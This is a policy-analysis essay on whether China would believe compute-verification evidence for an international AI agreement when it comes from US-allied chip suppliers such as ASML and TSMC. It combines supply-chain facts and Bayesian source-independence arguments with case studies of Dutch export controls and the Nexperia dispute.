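# Would China trust verification data from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and ASML?

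## What could chip-supplying states tell an AI inspectorate, and who has to believe them?

Several research groups have drafted or sketched international agreements that would limit how far states may develop artificial intelligence. Any such agreement would need verification, meaning checks on whether the parties are complying. Outsiders can see little of the training of an AI model, so the proposals focus on the advanced chips used for it, the one input that is physical, expensive and scarce. A few firms make those chips, and a few others make the machines that produce them. Many of these firms are in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. An international inspectorate, a body that would collect and judge evidence of compliance, could learn a good deal from their delivery, service and production records about who is able to train what.

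The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan are all American partners. The first two joined US limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. China would have to be a main party to any agreement that mattered, and it might well treat a Dutch or Taiwanese report as disguised American intelligence. Neither such an agreement nor an inspectorate exists, so an answer has to draw on proposals and on how states have behaved in comparable disputes.

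### Where the US–China talks stand

The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China that began in September 2026. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first talks on AI as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended the next day, and the two governments then announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, a channel for AI-related incidents, and another round of talks in November (for the Chinese version, see Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording (quoted in Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

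Nothing on the agenda resembles a limit on AI development. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, and analysts who expect little more than a scheme for reporting incidents.

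Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, though Washington had tightened its curbs on Chinese access to chip technology days before. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The year's most concrete AI commitment therefore has no verification and, as far as the public record shows, rests on one official's account.

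The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is unclear whether it went ahead, because neither government seems to have published an outcome by early December. At that point, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting that year. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That position bears on who might run an inspectorate.

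### What the suppliers know

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. A contract manufacturer prints the design onto silicon wafers, packaging plants join the processors to stacks of very fast memory, and other firms build the packaged chips into servers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies on this chain. MIRI's notes on chip production, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describe how few firms carry out each step. A "chokepoint firm" is any company that controls a step which others cannot easily replace.

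The Dutch company ASML is the clearest case. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. It also makes most of the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation below. These machines are very large and need spare parts and regular servicing by ASML's engineers, so the company knows which plant received each one and has a fair idea whether it is still running there. An inspectorate could use this information to get a close count of a country's printing capacity, but not to learn what each plant prints, since an immersion machine that makes AI processors can make phone chips the next day. This limit matters most in China, where Dutch licensing has kept EUV machines out and firms make AI chips on immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times.

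Japanese firms could provide other evidence. Tokyo Electron sells machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist, develop them and etch them, and Nikon builds immersion lithography machines. Other Japanese companies supply the resist and the blank wafers. Orders for these materials are useful evidence because a plant uses them up. A machine delivered years ago may be idle, but a plant that reorders resist every month is making something. However, the orders don't distinguish AI chips from car chips very well, and a plant that expects trouble can stockpile.

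Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has the records an inspectorate would want most, because it knows how many wafers it made, of which design and for which customer. In its notes, MIRI estimates that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. AI chips would be difficult to pass off as something else because they have a large memory capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Two or three companies in South Korea and the United States make the high-bandwidth memory, and their sales would give a rough cross-check on TSMC's figures.

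All of these records stop at about the same point. A manufacturer knows who placed the order, which may be a front company, but can't track the chip once a reseller has it. None of the suppliers can see what a chip computes. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it either, because Chinese organisations have rented computing capacity in data centres abroad without buying any restricted hardware. TechRadar reports that the US Commerce Department has now put restrictions on such rentals too.

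Some chips never pass through these suppliers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of checking an AI agreement and how each could be evaded. For analysis of customs data, it lists local manufacture and the use of older chips. China is already moving towards local manufacture. Bessent, again in TechRadar's account, attributes the scarcity of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 processor to China building its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If that industry grows, an inspectorate will learn less about China from TSMC's order book each year and will rely more on ASML's list of delivered machines.

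### How the proposals use these records

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. They expect developers to become able to spread one training run over many sites, and they think hidden data centres may be hard to find but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. MIRI's *Summary* of their report adds that many data centres don't train AI. Scher and Thiergart would first establish where the chips are at some starting date, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the plants that make them, and then monitor the chips with cameras or tamper-resistant electronics. Supplier records would be most useful at the start, when an inspectorate has to compare the stock a country declares with what suppliers shipped to it.

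*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Its notes suggest tracking new chips by monitoring the production of memory and processors, the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as EUV machines.

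To detect an illegal cluster, an inspectorate would need production logs for each wafer. An H100 running at half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic does about 10^15 operations a second, so a thousand of them reach 10^24 in roughly twelve days. A wafer holds about sixty processors of that size before defects, so the whole cluster would take perhaps twenty or thirty wafers, from plants that process tens of thousands a month. A higher limit would allow larger errors, but at this one TSMC's monthly totals would be no help. Outsiders have few ways to check wafer logs except against the company's other logs.

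Under the draft, chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines would not, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The Netherlands and Japan might therefore keep refusing to sell machines to China, much as they do now under export controls, while also reporting to the inspectorate on the machines China already has. Beijing would be unlikely to see them as neutral record-keepers.

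*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), puts less weight on the supply chain. It sets out six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Production records are not one of the six, but they would matter for one of the paper's sub-goals, establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

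*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, separates unilateral checking (satellites, intelligence) from cooperative checking, in which a "Prover" tries to demonstrate compliance to a "Verifier". They think unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of another state's computing infrastructure but are of limited use for finding out what its computers are doing. Supplier records fit neither category well. ASML can report on a Chinese plant without China's consent, as in unilateral checking, but the evidence belongs to a third country that is neither Prover nor Verifier.

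None of these works addresses, in its main findings, whether one party would believe records from a third country allied with the other. Distrust between the two main parties comes up throughout them. Scher and colleagues respond to it by protecting separate American and Chinese verification efforts, so that neither side has to rely on the other. Baker and colleagues come closer to the question of third countries. They list "untrusted suppliers" as a severe security challenge for features built into chips, though this concerns tampered hardware more than false reports, and they mark down national intelligence as "harder for third parties to verify".

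Some of their arguments would probably make China more suspicious. Scher and Thiergart write that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. Wasil and colleagues cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of American defence exports before and after shipment, as their precedent for customs analysis. Both points are technically fair, but from Beijing's perspective they present verification as an extension of the system that already keeps chips from China.

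### Who has to believe the data

Asking whether China would trust the data runs together three situations that need different things from the evidence.

If ASML's records showed more immersion machines in a Chinese plant than China had declared, Beijing could send someone to count them. Whether it accepted the finding would therefore depend on the consequences of admitting it and on how foolish a denial would look. Better data can do little more than make denial more damaging. The exception is when the central government doesn't know what a company, a province or a military unit has done, in which case a foreign record could be news to Beijing too.

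Unlike China, other governments won't know whether a disputed finding is true. The MIRI draft relies on sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupting a forbidden project, and most of these measures need the cooperation of countries with no strong stake in the dispute. Faced with a Dutch record and a Chinese denial, such a government will ask what motive the Netherlands has, whether its past reports were accurate, and whether anyone outside the American camp has examined the original records. China's objections matter here mainly as arguments to persuade these governments. A specific objection that the inspectorate can't answer would sway them, but a blanket complaint about Western bias probably wouldn't sway those that don't already share it.

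Reports that clear the United States get the least attention, yet China would badly need to know whether they were true. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, so China has little reason to sign anything if it can't check American restraint. The suppliers know a lot about American capacity, since TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and American plants use ASML's machines. But China would worry that someone had left a record out of a clean report, just as it would worry that someone had invented a record to accuse it. An accused state can demand to see the evidence and challenge it, while a clean report gives China nothing specific to challenge. Harack and colleagues count this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the general challenges of verifying AI agreements.

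The suppliers' view of the United States is also incomplete. Nvidia, one of the main memory makers and several of the largest toolmakers are American, so part of the evidence about American compliance would come from American companies. Hiding a large secret order would still require several firms in Taiwan, South Korea and probably the Netherlands to stay silent. How much that could reassure China depends on whether it sees those firms as independent of one another.

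## When does a second source add anything to the first?

Suppose the United States tells an inspectorate that China has broken the agreement, and a week later the Netherlands says the same. For a government deciding whom to believe, the Dutch report could justify a large change of view or none at all. Which it is often depends less on the quality of the Dutch evidence than on its connection to the American evidence.

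Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. It is simplest in odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, its odds are 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies those odds to 4 to 4, or a 50 percent chance.

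Multiplying by a second ratio is legitimate only if the two sources are independent, meaning that once you know whether a claim is true, one source's report doesn't help you predict the other's. Independent sources will still tend to agree, because they are looking at the same facts. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes each source by two numbers, the chance that it reports something when it is true and the chance that it reports the same thing when it is false. If the two numbers are equal, the source is guessing, and its reports shouldn't change anyone's mind.

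### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a neutral state puts the chance of a Chinese violation at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. It thinks American intelligence would report a violation 80 percent of the time if one had happened and 20 percent of the time if none had. A US report is therefore four times as likely if the violation is real, so it multiplies the odds by four and raises the state's estimate to 50 percent. An equally good and fully independent Dutch report multiplies the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

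Now suppose the state thinks there is a 50% chance that the Dutch are only relaying what Washington told them, in which case they would repeat the American report whether or not it was true. Given the US report, the chance of hearing the Dutch one is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if there was a violation and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if there wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

| The Dutch report | Its likelihood ratio | Chance of a violation after both reports |
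| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly independent | 4 | 80% |
| Even chance that it relays the US report | 1.5 | 60% |
| Certainly a relay | 1 | 50% |

An even chance that the Dutch report was relayed thus removes two-thirds of the gain. The 60 percent estimate also depends on how often the services report violations, not only on the fourfold ratio. If each service reported a violation 40 percent of the time when one had occurred and 10 percent of the time when none had, the ratio for a single report would still be four, but the possibly relayed Dutch report would raise the estimate only to about 56 percent.

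Hearing the Dutch agree also raises the neutral state's estimate of the chance that they are a relay from one half to two-thirds, because a relay always agrees and an independent service sometimes doesn't. If the Dutch instead reported that they had found no violation, they couldn't be relaying the American report, so their answer would count in full and bring the estimated chance of a violation back down to 20 percent.

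### How independence fails

A second source most obviously adds nothing when both sources got their information from the same place. The Dutch service may have received the American file, or both services may have bought the same satellite images. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a paper on how language models combine reports, calculates how much three agreeing reports, each 65 percent accurate, are worth at different levels of dependence. They count as three reports if they are independent given the truth, and as one if they share everything. Their value drops quickly as dependence rises. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, they are worth about 1.7 reports at 0.3 and about 1.3 at 0.6.

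Shared errors can sometimes reveal that one source copied another. Accurate sources agree on true things anyway, but they seldom make the same mistake by chance. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes a test in which the probability of copying rises with the number of false values that two sources share. In one of its examples, the sources share only correct values, and the test raises the probability that they are independent from 50 to 92 percent. An inspectorate could look for the same wrong serial number or misdated delivery in an American and a Dutch file. It would need the files themselves, because a conclusion alone contains too little detail for the test.

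The test would miss sources that share a motive. Two governments that both want to hold back China's chip industry could collect separate evidence and still read every ambiguous production log the same way. Philosophers have modelled unreliable sources as answering at random, and random errors rarely match. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) models them as systematically biased instead, which is much closer to what China suspects. On that assumption, the ordinary view that varied evidence confirms more than repeated evidence holds again, although more independence doesn't always mean stronger confirmation.

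One source's evidence may also reach the inspectorate through the other, as when an intelligence agency passes on an ASML record that was sound when it left the company. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, calculates the probability of such testimony by adding the chance that the witness reports a real item to the chance that the witness reports one that doesn't exist. If the record has the same 80 and 20 percent figures as before, and the agency passes on every real record but invents one in 10 percent of the cases where there is none, the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.9. Even a record that appeared in every violation and never otherwise would have a ratio of no more than 10 to 1 after passing through that agency.

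Finally, a source may choose to report only what suits it. Even if everything it reports is accurate and its own work, so that its accusations still count as evidence, its silence is very weak evidence of compliance. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states which enforce international rules publicise violations selectively, because each exposure raises the known rate of cheating and makes other states feel more threatened. They develop the argument from the history of nuclear non-proliferation, where the lack of a public accusation did not show that a country was complying.

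Commercial records have an advantage over intelligence reports here. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which a sender can say anything from those, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. In the second type, a receiver who knows that the sender has the evidence can treat silence as an admission. Outsiders can't do that with an intelligence service because they don't know what it has found. But they do know that ASML has delivery records, so they would notice if it reported every quarter and then skipped one.

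### Clean reports

The arithmetic works in reverse for a report that clears the United States. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China puts the chance of a secret American violation at 50 percent. An independent supplier would notice and report 80 percent of real violations, and would raise a false alarm 20 percent of the time when there was no violation. A clean report from it is four times as likely if the United States is complying as if it is not, so the report lowers China's estimate to 20 percent. If China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the supplier would cover for Washington whatever its records showed, the same report lowers the estimate only to 40 percent.

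More suppliers help only if their reasons for covering up are separate. Suppose three suppliers all report that the United States is clean, and China gives each a separate even chance of covering up. China's estimate of the chance that the United States is cheating falls to about 23 percent. If China thinks instead that Washington could silence either all three or none of them, three clean reports leave the estimate at 40 percent, the same as after one. Three honest suppliers with these error rates would all report clean only about half the time even if there were nothing to find, so perfect agreement would suggest coordination. A single form of American pressure that worked on Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese firms alike would weaken the reports as evidence more than a fairly strong suspicion of each firm separately.

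### Statements against interest

ASML earns money from Chinese plants and could lose orders and service contracts if an inspectorate found one of them in breach, so it has a reason to keep quiet. If, for example, it reported only 40 percent of real breaches and wrongly accused a customer in 2 percent of the cases without one, its accusation would have a ratio of 20. That would raise the neutral state's estimate of the chance of a breach from 20 percent to 83 percent, while a denial would lower it only to 13 percent. ASML's bias therefore makes its accusation stronger evidence, and its denial weaker evidence, than those of the disinterested source in the earlier example, which would have moved the same estimate to 50 percent with an accusation and to 6 percent with a denial.

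American courts reason similarly when they admit hearsay that was damaging to the speaker, on the ground that a reasonable person wouldn't have said it without believing it. In a criminal case, they also want corroboration if the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability. They are right to be careful, because a statement that looks damaging may have benefited the speaker in some other way. If Washington could reward ASML for accusing a Chinese plant, or punish it for protecting one, the accusation would no longer be against ASML's interest and would lose its extra weight.

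The idea also applies to governments. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, uses an earlier model by Calvert to argue that leaders can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser's. A Dutch report that the United States had hidden a large cluster would carry great weight in Beijing, because the Netherlands would be endangering its relations with its main ally. A report that American records were in order would involve no such risk and so would be less persuasive. If the United States kept the agreement, honest suppliers would send almost nothing but clean reports, so China would be relying on the least persuasive kind of evidence.

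### Biased messengers

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that a biased sender can still convey something this way, but only in broad categories. In a standard version of the model, the sender knows a number between 0 and 100, such as the percentage of a country's AI chips missing from its declaration, and every value is equally likely. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were 5 points higher. If the sender gave exact figures, the receiver would discount them, the sender would exaggerate more, and exact reporting would break down. At most, the sender can convey which of three ranges the number falls in: below about 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47.

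The categories get wider in the direction of the bias, so an alarmist source is least precise when alarm would be justified. If the sender wanted to push the receiver 25 points or more, no message would be informative. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem still holds. The model reasonably describes a government that announces a conclusion without its evidence. It fits a delivery log less well, since an inspectorate can check the log against a machine on a factory floor.

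Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator on the listener's side is more credible than a neutral one when persuading a state to make a concession because its opponent would otherwise fight. A neutral mediator who only wants peace has an incentive to say that the opponent will fight whether or not it is true, so nobody should believe the warning. A mediator on the state's side would advise standing firm if that were safe, so its advice to give way is credible. In one of Kydd's examples, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig truthfully told Argentina's generals in 1982 that Britain would fight for the Falklands, and they ignored him. In the other, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade in 1999 while Moscow was warning that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd notes that others doubt that Russia was still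 on Milosevic's side, or that the threat of invasion mattered much. If Kydd is right, a finding against China would gain most from the agreement of a country that Beijing considers a friend.

Verification also has to reassure each side that the other isn't cheating, and here Kydd's result reverses. In *The Honest Broker* (2005) he models two players who would each like to cooperate if they were sure the other wouldn't exploit them, and a mediator that knows something about how trustworthy each player is. If the players deal with each other only once, the mediator's reassurance is credible only if it would rather see no cooperation at all than see either side exploited. A mediator that wouldn't mind one side exploiting the other isn't credible, and Beijing would see the Netherlands that way if it thought the Dutch were comfortable with a secret American lead. A mediator that cares only about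 keeping cooperation going isn't credible either, which is a problem for an inspectorate, because its budget and purpose would depend on the agreement's survival. In the published version, Kydd (2006) finds that the wish to preserve a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias. Suppliers that reported for years, and were sometimes caught out or proved right, would therefore be more credible than suppliers asked for a single report in a crisis.

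Both of Kydd's models assume that the mediator knows something the parties don't. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, show that this assumption is essential. If a mediator learns everything from the parties, they have the same incentive to lie to it as to each other, and it can achieve nothing that they couldn't achieve by talking directly. In Fey and Ramsay's reanalysis of dispute management between 1937 and 1985, mediators who only carried information, with no source of their own, had no significant effect. They extend the argument to international institutions that depend on what states choose to report. An inspectorate that only collected American and Chinese declarations would have the same weakness. The need for an independent source is probably the best argument for supplier records, whatever the suppliers' politics, since China has no other legitimate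 way to obtain TSMC's production logs.

However, adding sources can backfire. The arithmetic above assumes that each source would report the same thing if it were the only one. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. The leader sometimes does better by excluding the loyal adviser, because the other is then more truthful. A supplier might likewise distort its figures if it knew they would appear beside an American estimate.

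### Getting states to hand over the evidence

Anyone judging whether a source is independent has to see where its information came from, which states and firms prefer to hide. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. Releasing the evidence would help to catch a violator, but it would also let a spy's target change its telephones or a competitor learn a firm's prices and customers. Their theory covers commercial data as well as intelligence, so it applies to ASML's customer list and TSMC's order book. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to disclose its input costs, saying this would hurt its firms, and outsiders could not tell whether the reason was genuine.

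The usual compromise is to publish the conclusion without the details. Carnegie and Carson think this fails because others can't use a bare conclusion, and have no reason to believe it when the state publishing it has a stake in the result. Sharing raw material with close allies doesn't solve the problem either. In their example, Washington might trust only the United Kingdom and Australia with raw intelligence, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

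Their solution is an international body that receives the sensitive details in confidence, has its own experts compare them with other information, and publishes only its findings. If it can send inspectors, it can use the confidential report as a tip and publish what the inspectors find instead. The protection doesn't have to be perfect. One official told them that member states expect a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but that they submit data anyway. ASML might be less willing to submit data if it thought China was one of those countries.

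*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) finds that after the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The effect on facilities is hard to isolate because the reforms came with the end of the Cold War, which the paper credits with making them possible. The finding on sharing is more plausible by itself, and it matches the conclusion of *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and the verifying body but is critical to effective arms control.

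States may share evidence selectively even when it will be kept confidential. Carnegie and Carson expect states to submit evidence against rivals and withhold evidence against friends, and outsiders usually can't tell what was withheld. Under an AI agreement, the Dutch government could give an inspectorate a full and accurate file on China and nothing on the United States. The secrecy that persuaded The Hague to share the file would also keep China from finding out whether the information came from Washington.

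### Beliefs and public positions

The calculations assume that a government starts with an open mind and says what it believes. The first assumption fails when China is the accused and its leaders know that they ordered no violation. Their starting estimate is then close to zero, and multiplying it by 4 or even by 16 leaves it close to zero, so the report mainly lowers their opinion of the source. Ordinary people reasoned similarly in the experiments in *The impact of partial source dependence on belief and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020). A first surprising report made participants trust the source less, further reports that agreed with it restored their trust, and news that the sources shared a background reduced it again.

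An accusation can sometimes even help the accused. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) models voters who know that a source wants the opposite of what they want, and shows that these voters can rationally think better of a candidate after the source attacks him. A government that regards American-linked evidence as hostile by design could respond to a Dutch accusation in the same way.

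Bayes' rule also doesn't determine what a government says in public. Admitting a violation is damaging, so Beijing might reject a report that it privately believed. Other governments know this and would expect a denial whether or not China was guilty, so a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change their view. A specific rebuttal is some evidence of innocence, since an innocent state can usually produce one more easily than a guilty state can. China's past public rejections of foreign evidence are likewise a poor guide to what officials in Beijing believed.

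## How independent of Washington are the Netherlands and ASML?

The 50% chance that a Dutch report merely repeats an American one was an invented figure, but a sceptical government could make a better estimate from the Dutch record. The Dutch government has tightened its controls on exports to China several times after American pressure, but in 2026 it publicly fought an American bill. ASML's record differs from the government's at several points, so an inspectorate, which might receive reports from either, would have to judge them separately.

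### The controls on lithography machines

According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), pressure from the first Trump administration led in 2019 to the block on selling EUV machines to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, says that the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, raised a pending shipment with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and that the export licence then lapsed. This is a weak source, a partisan newsletter arguing that Trump can move the Dutch without a new law. If the story is right, though, the Netherlands changed its policy because of evidence supplied by Washington, and a Chinese critic would suspect that any later Dutch report also relied on American evidence.

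The Netherlands aligned more closely with Washington in 2023. In October 2022 the United States had barred foreign companies that use American technology from selling certain advanced chips to China. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023) explains that the measure didn't cover the machines that make the chips, so Washington needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation. On 27 January 2023 both countries agreed to stop some shipments. The governments didn't announce the agreement because of its sensitivity, and its terms stayed unclear. That secrecy still matters for verification, because China can't rule out that the three governments also agreed to share information about Chinese buyers.

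Dutch licensing rules for the more advanced DUV machines followed in September 2023. Late that year the government partly revoked a licence ASML already held to ship two DUV models to China. Gore-Langton describes both steps in an account of "years of pressure".

The alignment was narrower than it sounds, however. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts China's share of ASML's equipment sales at about 15 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, after the Dutch had joined. It cites an estimate that the stock of DUV machines in Chinese plants has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more. A government that simply did what Washington wanted would probably not have allowed this growth. Some of the buying was a rush to get ahead of the next rules, but the Dutch government still left much of the trade open.

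The Dutch government has also taken over export licensing for two of ASML's older immersion machines from the United States. According to the newsletter Amuse on X, which cites ASML's own disclosures, this happened in September 2024, when the Dutch government updated its controls. The newsletter presents the change as the Dutch going along with American policy. It also means that the licence files for those machines are now in The Hague, where an inspectorate could ask for them without going through Washington.

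### The claim that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears"

The most damaging claim about ASML is that, in the months between the January agreement and the new rules, it offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China and to pass on information about its Chinese customers. Morales, in *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, summarises a 2025 Dutch book by two former Bloomberg journalists, Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc. By their account, the Dutch and American governments had an informal understanding that ASML would ship only a limited number of the DUV machines it was already under contract to deliver. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, sold more. The company allegedly made its offer after Rutte told him that it was on dangerous ground, that the Dutch government felt misled and humiliated, and that ASML had better win back Washington's trust.

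On 20 November 2025, ASML responded in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) that any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf was factually incorrect and significantly misleading. It also denied knowingly breaking an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government, and said it had warned the authors in writing that the book was inaccurate. These denials leave open how much ASML has told American officials about its customers in the ordinary course of complying with export rules. On the alleged offer, the journalists' reporting conflicts with the word of a company that has a strong motive to deny it.

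If the claim is true, a Chinese official would conclude that ASML works for Washington. An inspectorate should conclude that an American finding about a Chinese plant might only repeat ASML's records, because the information would have gone from ASML to the Americans. The records would be as accurate as before, but China would be less willing to let ASML's engineers into its plants, since it could no longer assume that they had come only to repair the machines.

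### Nexperia

The Nexperia affair shows American pressure in more detail, because a Dutch court made public some of what American officials had said. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, mass-produces simple components such as transistors. According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), the Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, and in December 2024 the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply.

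On 12 June 2025, officials of the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation told Dutch officials it was "problematic" that Nexperia's chief executive was still its Chinese owner, Zhang Xuezheng. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes this from the meeting's minutes in the court's ruling. According to the longer quotation carried by the broadcaster KION, he would almost certainly have to leave the post for Nexperia to qualify for an exemption from the list. In September, Washington extended the list to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

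On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. It let him block company decisions that could harm production in Europe. Van Gerven (2025) points out in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that Karremans acted one day after it became clear that the new American rule would cover Nexperia.

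Karremans told parliament two weeks later that no country had instructed him to issue the order and that he had consulted none. His letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), gives a domestic reason for the order, saying that Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own. The assurance may well be true of the order itself. The June meeting dealt with how Nexperia could escape the American list, and the published minutes don't show American officials asking for a Dutch order. But anyone who read the letter alongside the minutes, which became public at about the same time, could reasonably think the minister had left something out.

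Some of the evidence against Zhang was also unrelated to Washington. The judges found that he had made Nexperia order $200 million worth of silicon wafers from another of his companies when Nexperia needed about a third of that, and said his conduct "bordered on recklessness". Several of Nexperia's directors had brought the case, one day after the minister's order. In a later ruling the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, says that the minister's order played no role in the decision.

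Even so, the American rules helped cause the dispute that the judges had to settle. The judges found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy under the threat of coming sanctions. According to van Gerven, Zhang had resisted changes that would have let the company count as fully Dutch and so avoid the American restrictions. The court seems to have reached its own view of the facts, but much of what the Netherlands might report about Chinese companies would likewise be a Dutch judgment about a situation that Washington had partly created.

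Beijing then influenced the Dutch as well. On 4 October it restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where workers cut, package and test many of the company's chips, and some customers had to stop production. According to a second letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025), dated 19 November, the United States and China announced on 1 November that they had arranged for the exports to resume, and Karremans told parliament that his officials were still checking the reports about how this would work. He then suspended his order, partly to help the talks with China. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension "a constructive step".

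An American official could therefore raise the reverse of China's objection and ask whether the Dutch government would report a Chinese breach if China could respond by shutting down European car factories.

The ownership dispute continued in November 2026, when the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). ANP's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* adds that the judges forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily operations. Wingtech has accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). In its own lawsuit in China, it treats the Dutch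 measures as discriminatory restrictions by a foreign state.

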